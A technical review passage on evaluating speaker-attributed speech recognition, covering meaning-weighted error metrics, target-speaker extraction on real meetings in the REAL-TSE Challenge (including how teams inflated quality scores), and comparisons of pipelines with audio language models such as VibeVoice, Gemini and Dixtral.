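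tcpSemER is less helpful for speaker errors. The third row could describe a system that heard "yeah yeah yeah" from somebody else and added it to the wrong person's turn. This has little effect on the meaning of the sentence about Chris, but it is a failure to keep another voice out. tcpWER registers it clearly.

### Whether sentence similarity is a good judge

tcpSemER is meant to catch negation errors, among others, but sentence embeddings often handle negation badly. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) compares 60 embedding models. Most of those trained on all available kinds of sentence pairs gave a higher similarity to a sentence and its negation than to two sentences that differed by a synonym. Tawara and colleagues use all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which appears from its name to belong to this group. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026),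 which uses a different model, two nearly identical sentences about grant funding had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

The "it is lovely" example doesn't answer this objection, because the system replaced "lovely" with "not", losing the main content word as well. A harder test would compare "it is lovely" with "it is not lovely".

The house example has a similar problem. A's sentence gains "no" and B's loses it, while every other word stays the same. If we assume the model gives both pairs a similarity of 0.9, the errors are 0.1 × 5 and 0.1 × 4, and tcpSemER is 0.9/9, or 10%. That is less than half the 22.2% from tcpWER, even though the error changes who opposed the sale. The scorer also compares each utterance separately, so it can't detect that the objection has moved from one person to the other.

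Similarity scores can also be too strict. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, had five people judge whether each of 600 recognition errors changed the meaning. BERTScore, a widely used similarity score, flagged 91% of the errors that people considered harmful, but only 21% of the errors it flagged were harmful. This evidence is indirect for tcpSemER because tcpSemER uses a different model and a graded penalty instead of a yes-or-no decision.

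Von Neumann and colleagues raise a more practical objection in their 2025 paper. Scores of this kind depend on a particular trained model, so results are comparable only if everyone uses the same one. A similarity of 0.33 also can't be checked by hand the way a count of wrong words can.

Tawara and colleagues propose using tcpSemER alongside tcpWER, which is sensible given the evidence. A high tcpWER with a much lower tcpSemER suggests that many of the errors are fillers and rewordings, though a reader would need to check the transcript to rule out lost negations.

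A better similarity model might help, such as the one trained specifically on negated sentences in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023). The scorer could use such a model without changing the rest of the method. Other researchers ask a large language model to judge the errors directly. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), the judge decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. It compares them in both orders in each of three rounds, in case the order affects its answer.

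Language models did much better than BERTScore in the test by Gu and colleagues. When asked directly, a model agreed with the human majority on 90% of the errors. Agreement was 92.5% when a model followed a structured set of questions and saw the surrounding sentences. In one case, two systems transcribed an utterance that included "you have not changed the story". The first lost "not", and the second kept it but added "uh, well" earlier in the utterance. WER was 8.3% for the first and 16.7% for the second, while the score based on the language model's judgements was 8.3% for the first and 0% for the second. The recordings were classes and talks with mostly one speaker, so the test doesn't show whether a language model would notice a "no" attributed to the wrong speaker.

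## From mixed recordings to real conversations, 2025 to 2026

Much of the evidence that machines can follow one chosen voice, including the results for VoiceFilter and Xiaomi's models, comes from simulated mixtures of separately recorded voices rather than real conversations. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested target-speaker extraction, which outputs only the target's voice, on clips of real meetings and dinners. Systems made far more errors on these clips than their scores on simulated mixtures suggested.

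### What a simulated mixture contains

*LibriMix* (Cosentino, Pariente and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the most common ways to make mixed recordings. The software picks random audiobook recordings by two readers, sets each to a random loudness within an 8-decibel range, and adds them together. A noisy version also adds sound from coffee shops, restaurants and bars. In one common setup, the software cuts the longer recording to the length of the shorter one, so both readers talk throughout.

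Simulated mixtures let researchers compute scores such as SI-SDR and change one condition at a time. The survey *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) recommends keeping them for these reasons, alongside recorded conversations.

To test the effect of less overlap between voices, Cosentino and colleagues compared a network trained on full overlap with an ideal mask calculated from the clean recordings. At full overlap, the network improved SI-SDR by 15.3 dB and the mask by 13.8 dB. When the two readers took turns without overlapping, the network improved it by 31.9 dB and the mask by 43.7 dB. The network's error at 31.9 dB was small, but it had lost its advantage over the mask on recordings that should be easier.

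In real conversations, usually only one person talks at a time. Cosentino and colleagues put typical overlap at about 20% or less in meetings and casual dinners, although some dinner parties have much more. In meetings recorded for *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026), overlap averaged 3.9% with three people and 28.1% with eight. The overlaps are also short. *Lightweight Target-Speaker-Based Overlap Transcription for Practical Streaming ASR* (2025) reports that in ten hours of television debates chosen for heated discussion, overlap took up almost 16% of the time and about half of the overlaps lasted a second or less. For most of a conversation, a system therefore has to decide whether the one person talking is the target, which a fully overlapped mixture never requires.

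Audiobook readers don't react to each other by interrupting, laughing or saying "mm-hmm" at the end of someone else's sentence. Two unrelated passages may also be easier to separate by meaning, as Cherry's listeners eventually did, than the speech of people in one conversation, who share a subject and many of the same words.

Each audiobook reader used a different microphone in a different room, so a network could separate two recordings by their background sound without learning much about voices. Two teams that built systems for real conversations tried to prevent this. Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, mixed far-field voices only if they came from the same session, device and channel. Li, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *The SonicAGI System for the REAL-TSE Challenge*, added noise and echo to the enrolment recording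 separately from the mixture, so that the two would not share a recognisable sound.

### REAL-T

In *REAL-T*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test from five existing collections of real conversations: the Mandarin meetings of AliMeeting and AISHELL-4, the English business meetings of AMI, Amazon's dinner recordings, and the CHiME-6 dinner parties. Their software joined overlapping turns into a clip until no other turn overlapped it, and kept the clip if its overlaps totalled at least five seconds. For enrolment, it took up to five recordings per person, each at least five seconds long, from stretches where that person spoke alone.

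SI-SDR doesn't work on real recordings, so Li and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on the extracted audio and reported the token error rate (TER), which counts errors in English words or Chinese characters. These errors can come from the extraction or from the recogniser.

They first removed targets who spoke for less than 20% of a clip or said five words or fewer, some of whom had only laughed or hummed. On the remaining clips, called the BASE set, their first system had a TER of 124% on English and 110% on Mandarin, worse than the 100% an empty transcript would have scored.

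BASE was too hard to be useful for comparing systems, so Li and colleagues made an easier set called PRIMARY. Its clips last up to 30 seconds, and it tests whether a system can follow the person who talks the most. The same system's TER fell to 70% on English and 58% on Mandarin. PRIMARY's clips average 49% overlap, compared with 5% to 34% in the five collections, so they are not a representative sample of conversation.

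The table compares scores on the two-voice version of LibriMix with TER on PRIMARY. BSRNN is a network that processes frequency bands separately, and BSRNN-HR is a variant of it. VoxCeleb1 contains speech from online videos.

| System | Training data | Simulated, SI-SDR | Real Mandarin, TER | Real English, TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEF-TFGridnet | LibriMix, small set | 18.05 dB | 68.0% | 87.3% |
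| BSRNN-HR | LibriMix, small set | 15.91 dB | 70.0% | 79.0% |
| BSRNN-HR | LibriMix, large set | 17.99 dB | 63.4% | 74.6% |
| BSRNN-HR | VoxCeleb1 | 16.38 dB | 58.8% | 66.5% |

USEF-TFGridnet had the best simulated score of any system tested, but its token error rate (TER) on real English was 87%. A version of BSRNN-HR with almost the same simulated score had a TER nearly 13 points lower. Another version of BSRNN-HR, trained on VoxCeleb1, did worse than both on simulated mixtures but better on real conversations. Li and colleagues conclude that USEF-TFGridnet had overfitted to LibriMix, meaning that it had learned features of those recordings that don't carry over to others. A generative model, which produces new speech instead of filtering the mixture, did far worse, with a TER of 332% on Mandarin, partly because some of its output was English-sounding nonsense.

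TER on English rose from 43% with two speakers in a clip to 58% with three and 79% with four. Noise may explain part of this rise, because both dinner collections are noisy and have four people at the table. But TER also rose from 28% to 73% on Mandarin, which came only from meetings.

Results also depended heavily on the enrolment recording. For one target in one ten-second clip, Li and colleagues tried five enrolment recordings of the same person, and TER ranged from 44% to 130%. They think background noise in the worse recordings raised the error rate. Someone who tested only one recording could have concluded either that the system roughly worked or that it was useless.

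Li and colleagues used BSRNN to extract each of the four speakers, two men and two women, from a 25-second clip of an AMI meeting. It extracted one man fairly well, with a TER of 32%. The other man spoke the most overall, but when he was the target, the output was mostly the first man's speech, and TER was 201%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the first man's larger share of the talk at the start of the clip. In this case the system could pick out a voice, but the enrolment recording did not reliably determine which one.

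### The REAL-TSE Challenge

The group behind REAL-T and several collaborators then organised a competition, which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe in *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge*. The competition has 6,921 trials, each pairing a clip with an enrolment recording. Of these, 1,991 form the development set, which matches PRIMARY. Another 1,930 come from the same collections except AISHELL-4, and 3,000 come from new Mandarin and English conversations in meeting rooms, cafés, homes and cars. Each speaker in the new conversations wore a headset, and annotators used the headset recordings to transcribe and time each person's speech.

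In REAL-TSE Challenge (2026), the offline track let systems use the whole clip, while the online track, for uses such as hearing devices, limited the delay to 100 ms. A system adds delay when it waits for later sound before producing output. The rules give the example of a system that analyses sound in 20 ms windows, starts a new window every 10 ms, and waits for two further windows. Its delay is (20 − 10) + 2 × 10 = 30 ms. The organisers also measured delay by altering part of the input and timing how soon the output responded, because the delays that teams calculated did not always match the measured ones.

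The SonicAGI team, from Tsinghua University, used nearly all of the allowed delay. Its online network refines its output in twelve passes, so waiting for later sound in each pass would multiply the delay by twelve. The team let the network look ahead only once, by up to 80 ms, before the first pass. Processing added 16 ms, for a total of 96 ms.

Four scores determined the ranking:

- TER, calculated from a recogniser's transcript of the extracted audio
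- speaker similarity, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the extracted audio and the enrolment recording
- an activity score, which measures whether the output contains speech when the target is talking
- a quality score from a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate the sound

The organisers ranked the systems on each score and averaged the ranks. More than 100 teams registered, and 18 of them submitted 24 valid systems, 12 in each track. The baselines, which the organisers described as a lower bound, were versions of BSRNN trained only on LibriMix.

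In October 2026, the organisers published corrected results. Their software had normalised text wrongly, and one AMI meeting had speech labelled with the wrong speakers, so they excluded its 70 trials. Li, Sang and colleagues give corrected scores for their two SonicAGI systems, which finished fifth offline and third online:

| System | Track | TER | Activity score | Similarity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
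| SonicAGI | Offline | 53.8% | 0.851 | 0.472 | 3.26 |
| Better baseline | Offline | 73.9% | 0.829 | 0.418 | 2.87 |
| SonicAGI | Online | 59.0% | 0.848 | 0.480 | 3.11 |
| Better baseline | Online | 71.2% | 0.835 | 0.456 | 2.79 |

The offline winner came from MERL, Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory in the United States. In the uncorrected ranking that Klement and colleagues reproduce, it had the lowest TER, 61.3%, while SonicAGI had 68.0%. SonicAGI's corrected TER was 14 points lower, at 53.8%, although its system had not changed, so MERL's corrected TER is probably below 53.8%. The excluded trials were only 1.4% of the total, so most of SonicAGI's drop must have come from the text rules.

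An average TER, like an average SI-SDR, can hide trials in which the system followed the wrong person. An average of 54% could come from getting roughly half the words wrong every time, or from a TER of 30% on four trials out of five and 150% on the fifth.

### Training on real conversations

The best teams gained more from their training data than from new kinds of network. MERL enlarged the BSRNN baseline and trained it in four stages. TER on the development set was 53% after training on fully overlapped mixtures, and 44% after adding simulated conversations with noise and echo. Mixtures of voices from distant microphones brought it down to 39%, and real conversations to 37%.

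Training on real conversations is difficult because there is no clean recording for the network to imitate. Klement and colleagues made a substitute from the recordings of the microphone each speaker wore. They removed other voices with an earlier version of their own system, discarded segments that a speech recogniser still transcribed badly, and filtered the remaining sound to match what the distant microphone had picked up.

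SonicAGI also got better results by training on real recordings. Its online system had a TER of 70.3% when trained only on simulated mixtures (about the same as the baseline), 60.6% with only remixed speech from real meetings, and 59.0% with both.

### Testing the activity score

The activity score is an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the output's speech time during which the target was really talking. Recall is the share of the target's talking time during which the output contains speech. The formula is:

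F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the newly recorded clips, the target speaks for an average of 73% of the time. A system that outputs speech constantly would have a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of about 0.84. This is an estimate based on the average share. The share ranges from 31% to 100% across clips, which would probably make the average F1 slightly lower. The four baselines scored between 0.830 and 0.835 on these clips, so on this measure they were no better than a system that ignores the enrolment recording and outputs speech constantly.

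The 12 valid offline systems scored close together, from 0.819 to 0.871 over both evaluation sets. In *PS4*, Ning, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the highest-scoring system, which they trained directly on labels of when the target was talking.

Wang and colleagues found that F1 increased with the target's share of the clip and took this as a sign of more reliable detection. A system that labels the whole clip as target speech would show the same trend, with an F1 of 0.57 when the target speaks 40% of the time and 0.95 at 90%.

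Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined in F1. During MERL's training, F1 rose only from 0.86 to 0.88, but precision rose from 0.82 to 0.93 while recall fell from 0.93 to 0.85. The target speaks about 75% of the time in the development set, so these figures imply that the system was quiet during roughly 40% of the target's silences at first and roughly 80% at the end, a large improvement in keeping other voices out.

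The activity score also doesn't measure whose speech the output contains. If A and B talk at once and the system extracts A instead of B, the timing is still right. Since the target speaks in every clip, the challenge doesn't test whether a system stays silent when the target is absent, although many teams trained their systems to stay silent in that case.

### Distance and devices

In the new recordings, two high-quality microphones and a phone captured each conversation at the same time, so the organisers could compare devices on the same speech. They averaged TER over all valid systems:

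| Enrolment device | Clip from nearer microphone | Clip from farther microphone | Clip from phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer microphone | 61.2% | 70.6% | 54.4% |
| Farther microphone | 66.0% | 69.6% | 61.6% |
| Phone | 61.7% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| Headset | 61.0% | 69.9% | 65.7% |

The device that recorded the clip mattered more than the one that recorded the enrolment sample. Clips from the farther microphone, which picked up more echo and noise, were the hardest with every kind of enrolment. Headset enrolment, which should have been the cleanest, gave no consistent advantage. The type of place did not reliably predict difficulty, and meeting rooms were not consistently easier than restaurants. The organisers suggest this is because conversations in the same kind of place varied so much in overlap, loudness and distance.

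For clips recorded on a phone, average speaker similarity was 0.547 with enrolment from a phone and 0.375 with enrolment from the nearer microphone. But TER was worse with the phone enrolment, at 58.6% against 54.4%. The similarity score evidently reflects the sound of the device as well as the person's voice.

### Raising scores without better extraction

The organisers originally planned to rank quality with DNSMOS OVRL, a neural network's estimate of how good a recording sounds. It needs no clean copy of the voice, so it is convenient for real conversations. Its scores had also differed between real and simulated recordings. In *AlphaFlowTSE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on noisy simulated mixtures. It scored 3.11 on those mixtures, but 1.80 on the English clips of REAL-T and 1.98 on the Mandarin clips.

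But anyone can run the network that produces the OVRL score during training and adjust a system until its score rises. Near the end of the challenge, the organisers noticed that some recordings had unusually high OVRL scores but did not sound correspondingly good. Klement and colleagues became suspicious because several entries scored above 3.5, while clean speech from a standard collection scores only about 3.2.

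One team had gone further and made tiny changes, calculated to raise the quality and similarity scores without improving the extraction, to the waveform of its finished audio. The organisers ruled the submission invalid and excluded it from the ranking.

Klement and colleagues then made such changes to their own system's output to show how far the scores could move. The quality score rose from 2.83 to 4.07 and speaker similarity from 0.52 to 0.99, while TER stayed at 37% and the activity score at 0.88. The changes were barely perceptible, so a listener would have heard the same extraction with the same mistakes. The researchers did not try to manipulate the recogniser behind TER, so the experiment doesn't show that TER is immune to manipulation.

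Ordinary training can cause a milder version of this effect. MERL had included both scores among its training goals with small weights. When the team retrained the system without them, TER stayed the same, but similarity fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The researchers heard no significant difference in how much the voice sounded like the target. Training harder for similarity made the system produce sounds resembling the target's voice when nobody was speaking.

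The organisers checked the quality score, OVRL, against human listeners' ratings of the top five systems. In the offline track, the correlation between the two was 0.18, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For P808, an older variant of the same tool, it was 0.47. The organisers made P808 the official score, though a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

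Even a genuine quality score is weak evidence of whose words the output contains. The offline team with the highest P808 score (3.44) had the worst TER in the uncorrected ranking (82.7%) and the lowest activity score.

The organisers recommend that future challenges keep at least one ranking score hidden or have people check it. They would forbid teams from training on the final scores or using them to choose between outputs, and would require teams to disclose any processing designed around the scores. They also recommend that someone listen to the output of systems that do well on one score and poorly on related ones.

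Klement and colleagues asked the organisers to drop both the quality and similarity scores unless they could replace them with scores that no team had optimised. The organisers replaced the quality score but kept the similarity score, where they had seen a similar problem that affected the results less. P808 probably remained reliable partly because teams had been optimising for OVRL, and it may be less reliable in a competition that announces it in advance.

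## Audio language models transcribe meetings, 2026

The systems in the REAL-TSE Challenge produced audio of one person. A meeting transcript must include everyone's words and attribute each turn to the right speaker. By 2026 developers had three ways to produce one.

Modular pipelines use separate parts for diarization, recognition and sometimes separation. For example, DiCoW transcribes one person at a time using speaking times from DiariZen. Pipelines still dominate the research competitions on distant speech. PyTorchKR's *NVIDIA, 40개 언어 받아쓰기와 화자 구분, 번역을 한 모델로 처리하는 Nemotron 3.5* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, makes the usual complaint that each extra part is another model to run and that mistakes in an early part carry over into later ones. A pipeline also produces only a transcript, so summarising the meeting takes another model.

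Specialised language models transcribe speech, label the speakers and mark the times in one step. Microsoft's VibeVoice and Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 both started as general language models, which their developers then trained to do this for long recordings. They model language better than a conventional recogniser and can process a long stretch of conversation at once. According to Tawara and colleagues, models trained this way typically lose general abilities such as summarising.

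The third option is to give the recording to a general model such as Google's Gemini and ask for a transcript with speaker labels and timestamps. The same model can then answer questions about the meeting. General models are very good at ordinary transcription. In The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, Gemini 3 Flash has a word error rate of 3.1%, compared with 4.2% for OpenAI's specialised Whisper, although Google did not train Gemini specifically for transcription.

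### One stream of text for every speaker

A language model writes one word after another, but people in a meeting sometimes talk at the same time. Most language models that transcribe several speakers handle this with serialized output, which puts everyone's words into a single stream of text and marks where the speaker changes. *Speaker Attributed Automatic Speech Recognition Using Speech Aware LLMS* (2026) gives an example instruction to transcribe the recording and add a numbered speaker tag before each turn. For the house example, the correct output would be a tag for speaker 1, "we should sell the house", a tag for speaker 2, and "no we should not".

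The output stream usually follows the order in which people start speaking. Suppose B interrupts at 1.5 s, while A is still saying "the house", and they overlap for half a second. The model should finish A's sentence before writing B's, so it has to use that half second of sound twice, once to transcribe A without B and once to transcribe B without A. This is a demanding test of picking out a voice. If B only says "yeah" during the overlap, though, the model can skip it and miss just one word.

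The speaker tags matter as much as the words. A model that leaves out the second tag attributes all of B's sentence to A, even if it gets every word right. Each tag also has to refer to the same person for the whole meeting, so the model has to match a voice in the fiftieth minute to one from the first.

Polok and colleagues object to adapting general language models in this way. The model needs new symbols for speaker changes, so developers have to retrain at least part of it. It also needs a lot of conversation data to learn the new format, because its previous training was mostly on text with a simpler structure. That retraining can make the model lose the ability to reason, summarise and answer questions, which was the reason for using a general model.

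Polok and colleagues also argue that one long stream takes more computation to write than separate transcripts, because the work of generating text grows with the square of its length. If four people each say 1,000 words, one stream takes 4,000², or 16 million, units of work, while four separate transcripts take 4 × 1,000², or 4 million. Separate transcripts require processing the audio four times, but the researchers expect the reduction in text-generation work to outweigh this as language models get larger.

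Forgetting matters less for a model that only transcribes. Mistral kept the single stream for Voxtral Transcribe 3, where optional markers make the model write speaker numbers and each turn's start and end times. A single stream also lets the model use everything that others have said so far. If one voice proposes selling the house and the next words are "no we should not", the content suggests a change of speaker.

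### Three approaches on the same recordings

In March 2026, Tawara and colleagues compared the three approaches on two-person interviews from Mixer 6 (about 14% overlap), office meetings of three to seven people from NOTSOFAR-1 (about 29%), and the test dinners from Amazon's corpus, which have four people and background music (about 25%). Every system in the table used one distant microphone. The collar was 5 s for tcpWER, which also accounts for when each word was said, and 0.25 s for DER.

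| Recordings | System | cpWER | tcpWER | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | DiCoW (pipeline) | 14.5% | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| | VibeVoice | 16.0% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | 19.4% | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 58.3% | 115.5% | 78.5% |
| Office meetings | DiCoW (pipeline) | 23.2% | 24.6% | 7.7% |
| | VibeVoice | 35.8% | 36.6% | 18.5% |
| | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | 54.4% | 58.1% | 30.0% |
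| | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 39.1% | 126.3% | 74.7% |
| Dinners | DiCoW (pipeline) | 34.0% | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| | VibeVoice | 68.8% | 70.7% | 35.8% |
| | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 91.2% | 111.1% | 98.4% |

VibeVoice came close to the pipeline on the interviews. By cpWER, it made 54% more errors than DiCoW on the office meetings and twice as many on the dinners. Voxtral writes its own speaker tags, with no limit on how many it can use. It has no score for the dinners because it tagged more than 50 speakers in some of them, although only four people were at the table.

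Several of the researchers had helped to build the pipelines they tested, so they had a stake in the result. But some of their choices favoured the language models. For example, they left out the CHiME-6 dinner parties, partly because those sessions last more than two hours, longer than most of these models can process. The datasets differ in number of speakers, overlap and noise, so the comparison doesn't show which of these factors hurt VibeVoice most.

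Extra microphones helped the pipelines on the harder recordings. A system from the Japanese company NTT, which combines several microphones to separate the voices before recognising them, had a cpWER of 14.5% on the office meetings and 23.6% on the dinners. VibeVoice takes only one microphone at a time, so Tawara and colleagues ran it on each one and merged the transcripts by voting. This cut its cpWER to 29.1% on the meetings and 58.4% on the dinners, still far higher than the NTT system's. Differences between microphones indicate where each person is sitting, which is the cue human listeners find easiest to follow. Voting on finished transcripts uses that cue only indirectly.

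On the interviews, the merged VibeVoice transcripts had a tcpWER of 10.8%, slightly better than the best system in the 2024 CHiME challenge, which had 10.9%. For two people in a quiet setting, a language model with several microphones is therefore about as good as a specialised pipeline.

### Right words at the wrong times

On the office meetings, Gemini's cpWER of 39.1% was close to VibeVoice's, but its tcpWER was 126.3%, worse than an empty transcript would have scored. Tawara and colleagues attribute the high tcpWER to poor diarization and conclude that general models aren't ready for this task.

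Diarization covers both who spoke and when. cpWER already penalises words attributed to the wrong speaker, so Gemini's 39.1% includes any errors from wrong speaker labels. The other 87.2 points come from the time limit.

In the house example, suppose a system transcribes all nine words correctly and assigns them to the right speakers, but its timestamps are 10 seconds late. Its cpWER is 0%, while its tcpWER is 200%, because each word counts as one deletion and one insertion. DER without a collar is also 200%, since the system misses all 3.3 seconds of real speech and reports 3.3 seconds of speech where nobody is talking.

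On the office meetings, each correct word that Gemini placed more than 5 s from its true position would have added two errors. Wrong timestamps on about 44% of the words would be enough to explain the whole gap and make a mediocre transcript score worse than an empty one. That is possible, because a cpWER of 39.1% means that at least 60.9% of the words were correct. Some of those correct words may have been chance matches of common words from different parts of the meeting, which the time limit would also remove.

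Other Gemini models had similar results. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for AMI business meetings recorded with headsets on its page *Multi-speaker Transcription on AMI-IHM English*. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower WER than VibeVoice (17.6% against 18.8%) and a slightly higher cpWER (22.3% against 20.4%), but its tcpWER was 63.7%, against 20.8% for VibeVoice. VibeVoice also writes its timestamps as text, so a language model can learn to produce accurate ones.

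Newer scores, from June 2026, cover short meeting excerpts. The table combines Wizwand's *Speaker-attributed Speech Recognition on AMI-SDM Short-form*, for the AMI meetings recorded with one distant microphone, and *Speaker-attributed Speech Recognition on AliMeeting Short-form*, for the Mandarin meetings.

| Recordings | System | WER | cpWER | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | VibeVoice | 24.7% | 28.8% | 13.4% |
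| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 40.0% | 50.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 30.8% | 33.0% | 40.4% |
| AliMeeting | VibeVoice | 27.4% | 29.3% | 10.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 39.3% | 56.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 18.8% | 19.0% | 30.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made about a third fewer word errors than VibeVoice on the Mandarin meetings, although its DER was nearly three times as high. Its cpWER was only 0.2 points above its WER, which suggests that it attributed almost every word it recognised to the right person. The difference was 9.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's models had become much better at telling people apart. Short excerpts are an easier test than whole meetings, because the model doesn't have to recognise someone who speaks again after half an hour.

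Recording length may also explain why Gemini 3.0 Flash did worse on two-person interviews than on office meetings with up to seven people. The interviews were about two and a half times as long on average. Tawara and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Newer general models such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 seem to have no published scores on these recordings, so the comparison probably understates what general models could do by the end of 2026. Google has also released a dedicated transcription model, and *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* lists speaker labels and word-level timestamps among the model's features.

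### A better DER and a worse transcript

DER can also mislead in comparisons between specialised systems. On the interviews, VibeVoice's DER of 9.9% was less than half of DiCoW's 21.1%, but DiCoW's transcript was more accurate, with a cpWER of 14.5% against VibeVoice's 16.0%.

DiCoW's timing errors on the interviews were probably mostly at the edges of speech and in pauses, where there are no words to transcribe. Treating a one-second pause as speech adds a second of false alarm to DER but leaves the transcript the same. Most of the errors can't have been speech assigned to the wrong person, because a word under the wrong label usually counts as two errors, and mislabelling a fifth of the speech would by itself have raised cpWER to about 40%.

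Tawara and colleagues used voting to merge the output from several microphones for both DiCoW and VibeVoice on all three sets of recordings. Voting improved the words but made the start and end times less accurate, so cpWER fell and DER rose in all six cases. On the dinners, DiCoW's cpWER fell from 34.0% to 29.7%, while its DER rose from 27.2% to 34.1%.

Diarization error rate (DER) gives some indication of transcript quality. On the meeting and dinner recordings, DiCoW beat VibeVoice on both, and on the dinners a DER of 35.8% came with a very poor transcript. But a ten-point gap in DER can come from something that doesn't affect the words at all.

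### Where the errors fall

In the office meetings, the 32% of utterances that overlapped with someone else's speech accounted for about 90% of the errors. Tawara and colleagues conclude from this that overlap is the main obstacle to transcribing conversation.

The contrast between 32% and 90% exaggerates the effect of overlap, because the overlapped utterances were much longer. The longer someone talks, the more likely someone else is to speak at the same time. The overlapped utterances contained 176,608 of the 235,740 words, or 75%, so they would have produced three quarters of the errors even if every word had been equally hard to transcribe.

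Both VibeVoice and NTT's multi-microphone pipeline still made about three times as many errors per word when someone else spoke during the utterance. VibeVoice got 44.3% of the words wrong in overlapped utterances and 13.5% in the others, while NTT's pipeline got 17.9% and 6.4% wrong.

On the interviews, overlap explains all of VibeVoice's deficit. It got 12.0% of words wrong on utterances without overlap, against 13.3% for DiCoW, but 20.1% on overlapped ones, against 16.0%. On the dinners, overlap explains only part of the deficit. VibeVoice got 51.5% of words wrong even in utterances that nobody interrupted, against 34.6% for DiCoW, so the distance, echo and music must have hurt it too.

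Tawara and colleagues examined the transcripts and found that VibeVoice often wrote down only the dominant voice during an overlap. It was especially likely to omit short remarks that fell entirely inside someone else's sentence. This keeps other voices out of the dominant speaker's text, but the system selects that speaker only because their voice is stronger, so the quieter person's words are missing even when a reader wants them.

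DiCoW tended to make the opposite mistake. In meetings with more than four people, it added many words that nobody had said at that point. Its diarization system often found too many speakers, and because DiCoW runs once per speaker, it also produced a transcript for each invented speaker. VibeVoice counted the speakers correctly in 77.5% of the meetings and DiCoW in 71.9%, but counting more accurately didn't make VibeVoice better at transcribing what those speakers said.

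Some of VibeVoice's errors had little effect on meaning. On the interviews, it had a higher tcpWER than NTT's pipeline (16.3% against 15.3%) but a lower tcpSemER (7.5% against 8.1%), the version that weights errors by how much they change the meaning. Fillers such as "um" may explain why the two metrics rank the systems differently.

### Giving a language model one speaker at a time

In June 2026, Polok and colleagues presented Dixtral, which avoids serialized output by combining a language model with DiCoW's method. They took an earlier Voxtral model, which understands speech but can't tell speakers apart, and added DiCoW's adjustments to the part that processes sound. Like DiCoW, Dixtral runs once for each person, so the language model transcribes only one speaker at a time. Polok and colleagues left the language model unchanged during training, so it could not lose its other skills.

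They compared the cpWER of five systems on real conversations and on simulated mixtures of one, two and three audiobook readers.

| cpWER | Office meetings | AMI | Interviews | One reader | Two readers | Three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCoW 3.3 | 26.6% | 18.6% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 21.7% |
| Dixtral | 29.1% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 23.5% |
| VibeVoice | 35.8% | 33.7% | 16.0% | 2.1% | 50.8% | 72.8% |
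| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | 54.4% | 42.3% | 19.4% | 2.0% | 28.2% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 39.1% | 56.3% | 58.3% | 4.5% | 23.3% | 84.7% |

Dixtral was slightly worse than DiCoW on every set and better than the other language models on nearly all of them. Its average was 15.4%, against 35.2% for VibeVoice. Much of that lead came from the simulated mixtures. On the three sets of real conversations, the averages were 21.1% and 28.5%, a lead of about 7 points instead of 20. The interviews are the fairest test because Polok and colleagues did not use that collection in training, and there Dixtral led VibeVoice by only 1.6 points.

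VibeVoice's results on the readers are consistent with transcribing only the dominant voice. It was nearly perfect with one reader, but its cpWER was 50.8% with two and 72.8% with three. A system that transcribed one of several equally talkative people perfectly and ignored the rest would have a cpWER of 50% with two people and 67% with three.

Dixtral's own weak point was three readers at once, where its error jumped to 23.5% because of the diarization. When Polok and colleagues supplied the true speaking times, every version of Dixtral scored between 3.5% and 5.6% on the same mixtures. The language model could transcribe each person's words when given the correct speaking times, but it depended on another system to provide them.

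Polok and colleagues also tried changing the language model itself. Training a small set of weights added inside it cut the error on office meetings from 26.3% to 21.3% when the system had the true speaking times. Further training on questions and summaries raised the error on the interviews from 14.5% to 26.1%. They suggest training on both tasks together, but did not try it.

### Building the diarization system into the model

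If knowing who is talking limits a system like Dixtral, better diarization should improve the transcript without changing the recogniser. *Nemotron 3 Diarization* tested this in November 2026 by giving the same version of DiCoW speaking times from different sources. On NOTSOFAR-1's single-microphone recordings of office meetings, tcpWER was 25.6% with DiariZen, 19.0% with NVIDIA's new system and 15.5% with the true times. The new system removed about two thirds of the errors that came from diarization. The previous best result on these recordings was 23.6%.

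NVIDIA's system can track eight people, twice as many as its predecessor. Its developers also added a training penalty for marking speech in a column not assigned to any speaker, which addresses the invented speakers that had hurt DiCoW. The penalty cut the average error in the number of speakers from 0.22 to 0.16 per recording. DER was 10.4% with or without the penalty, so it again did not reflect a difference that matters for a transcript.

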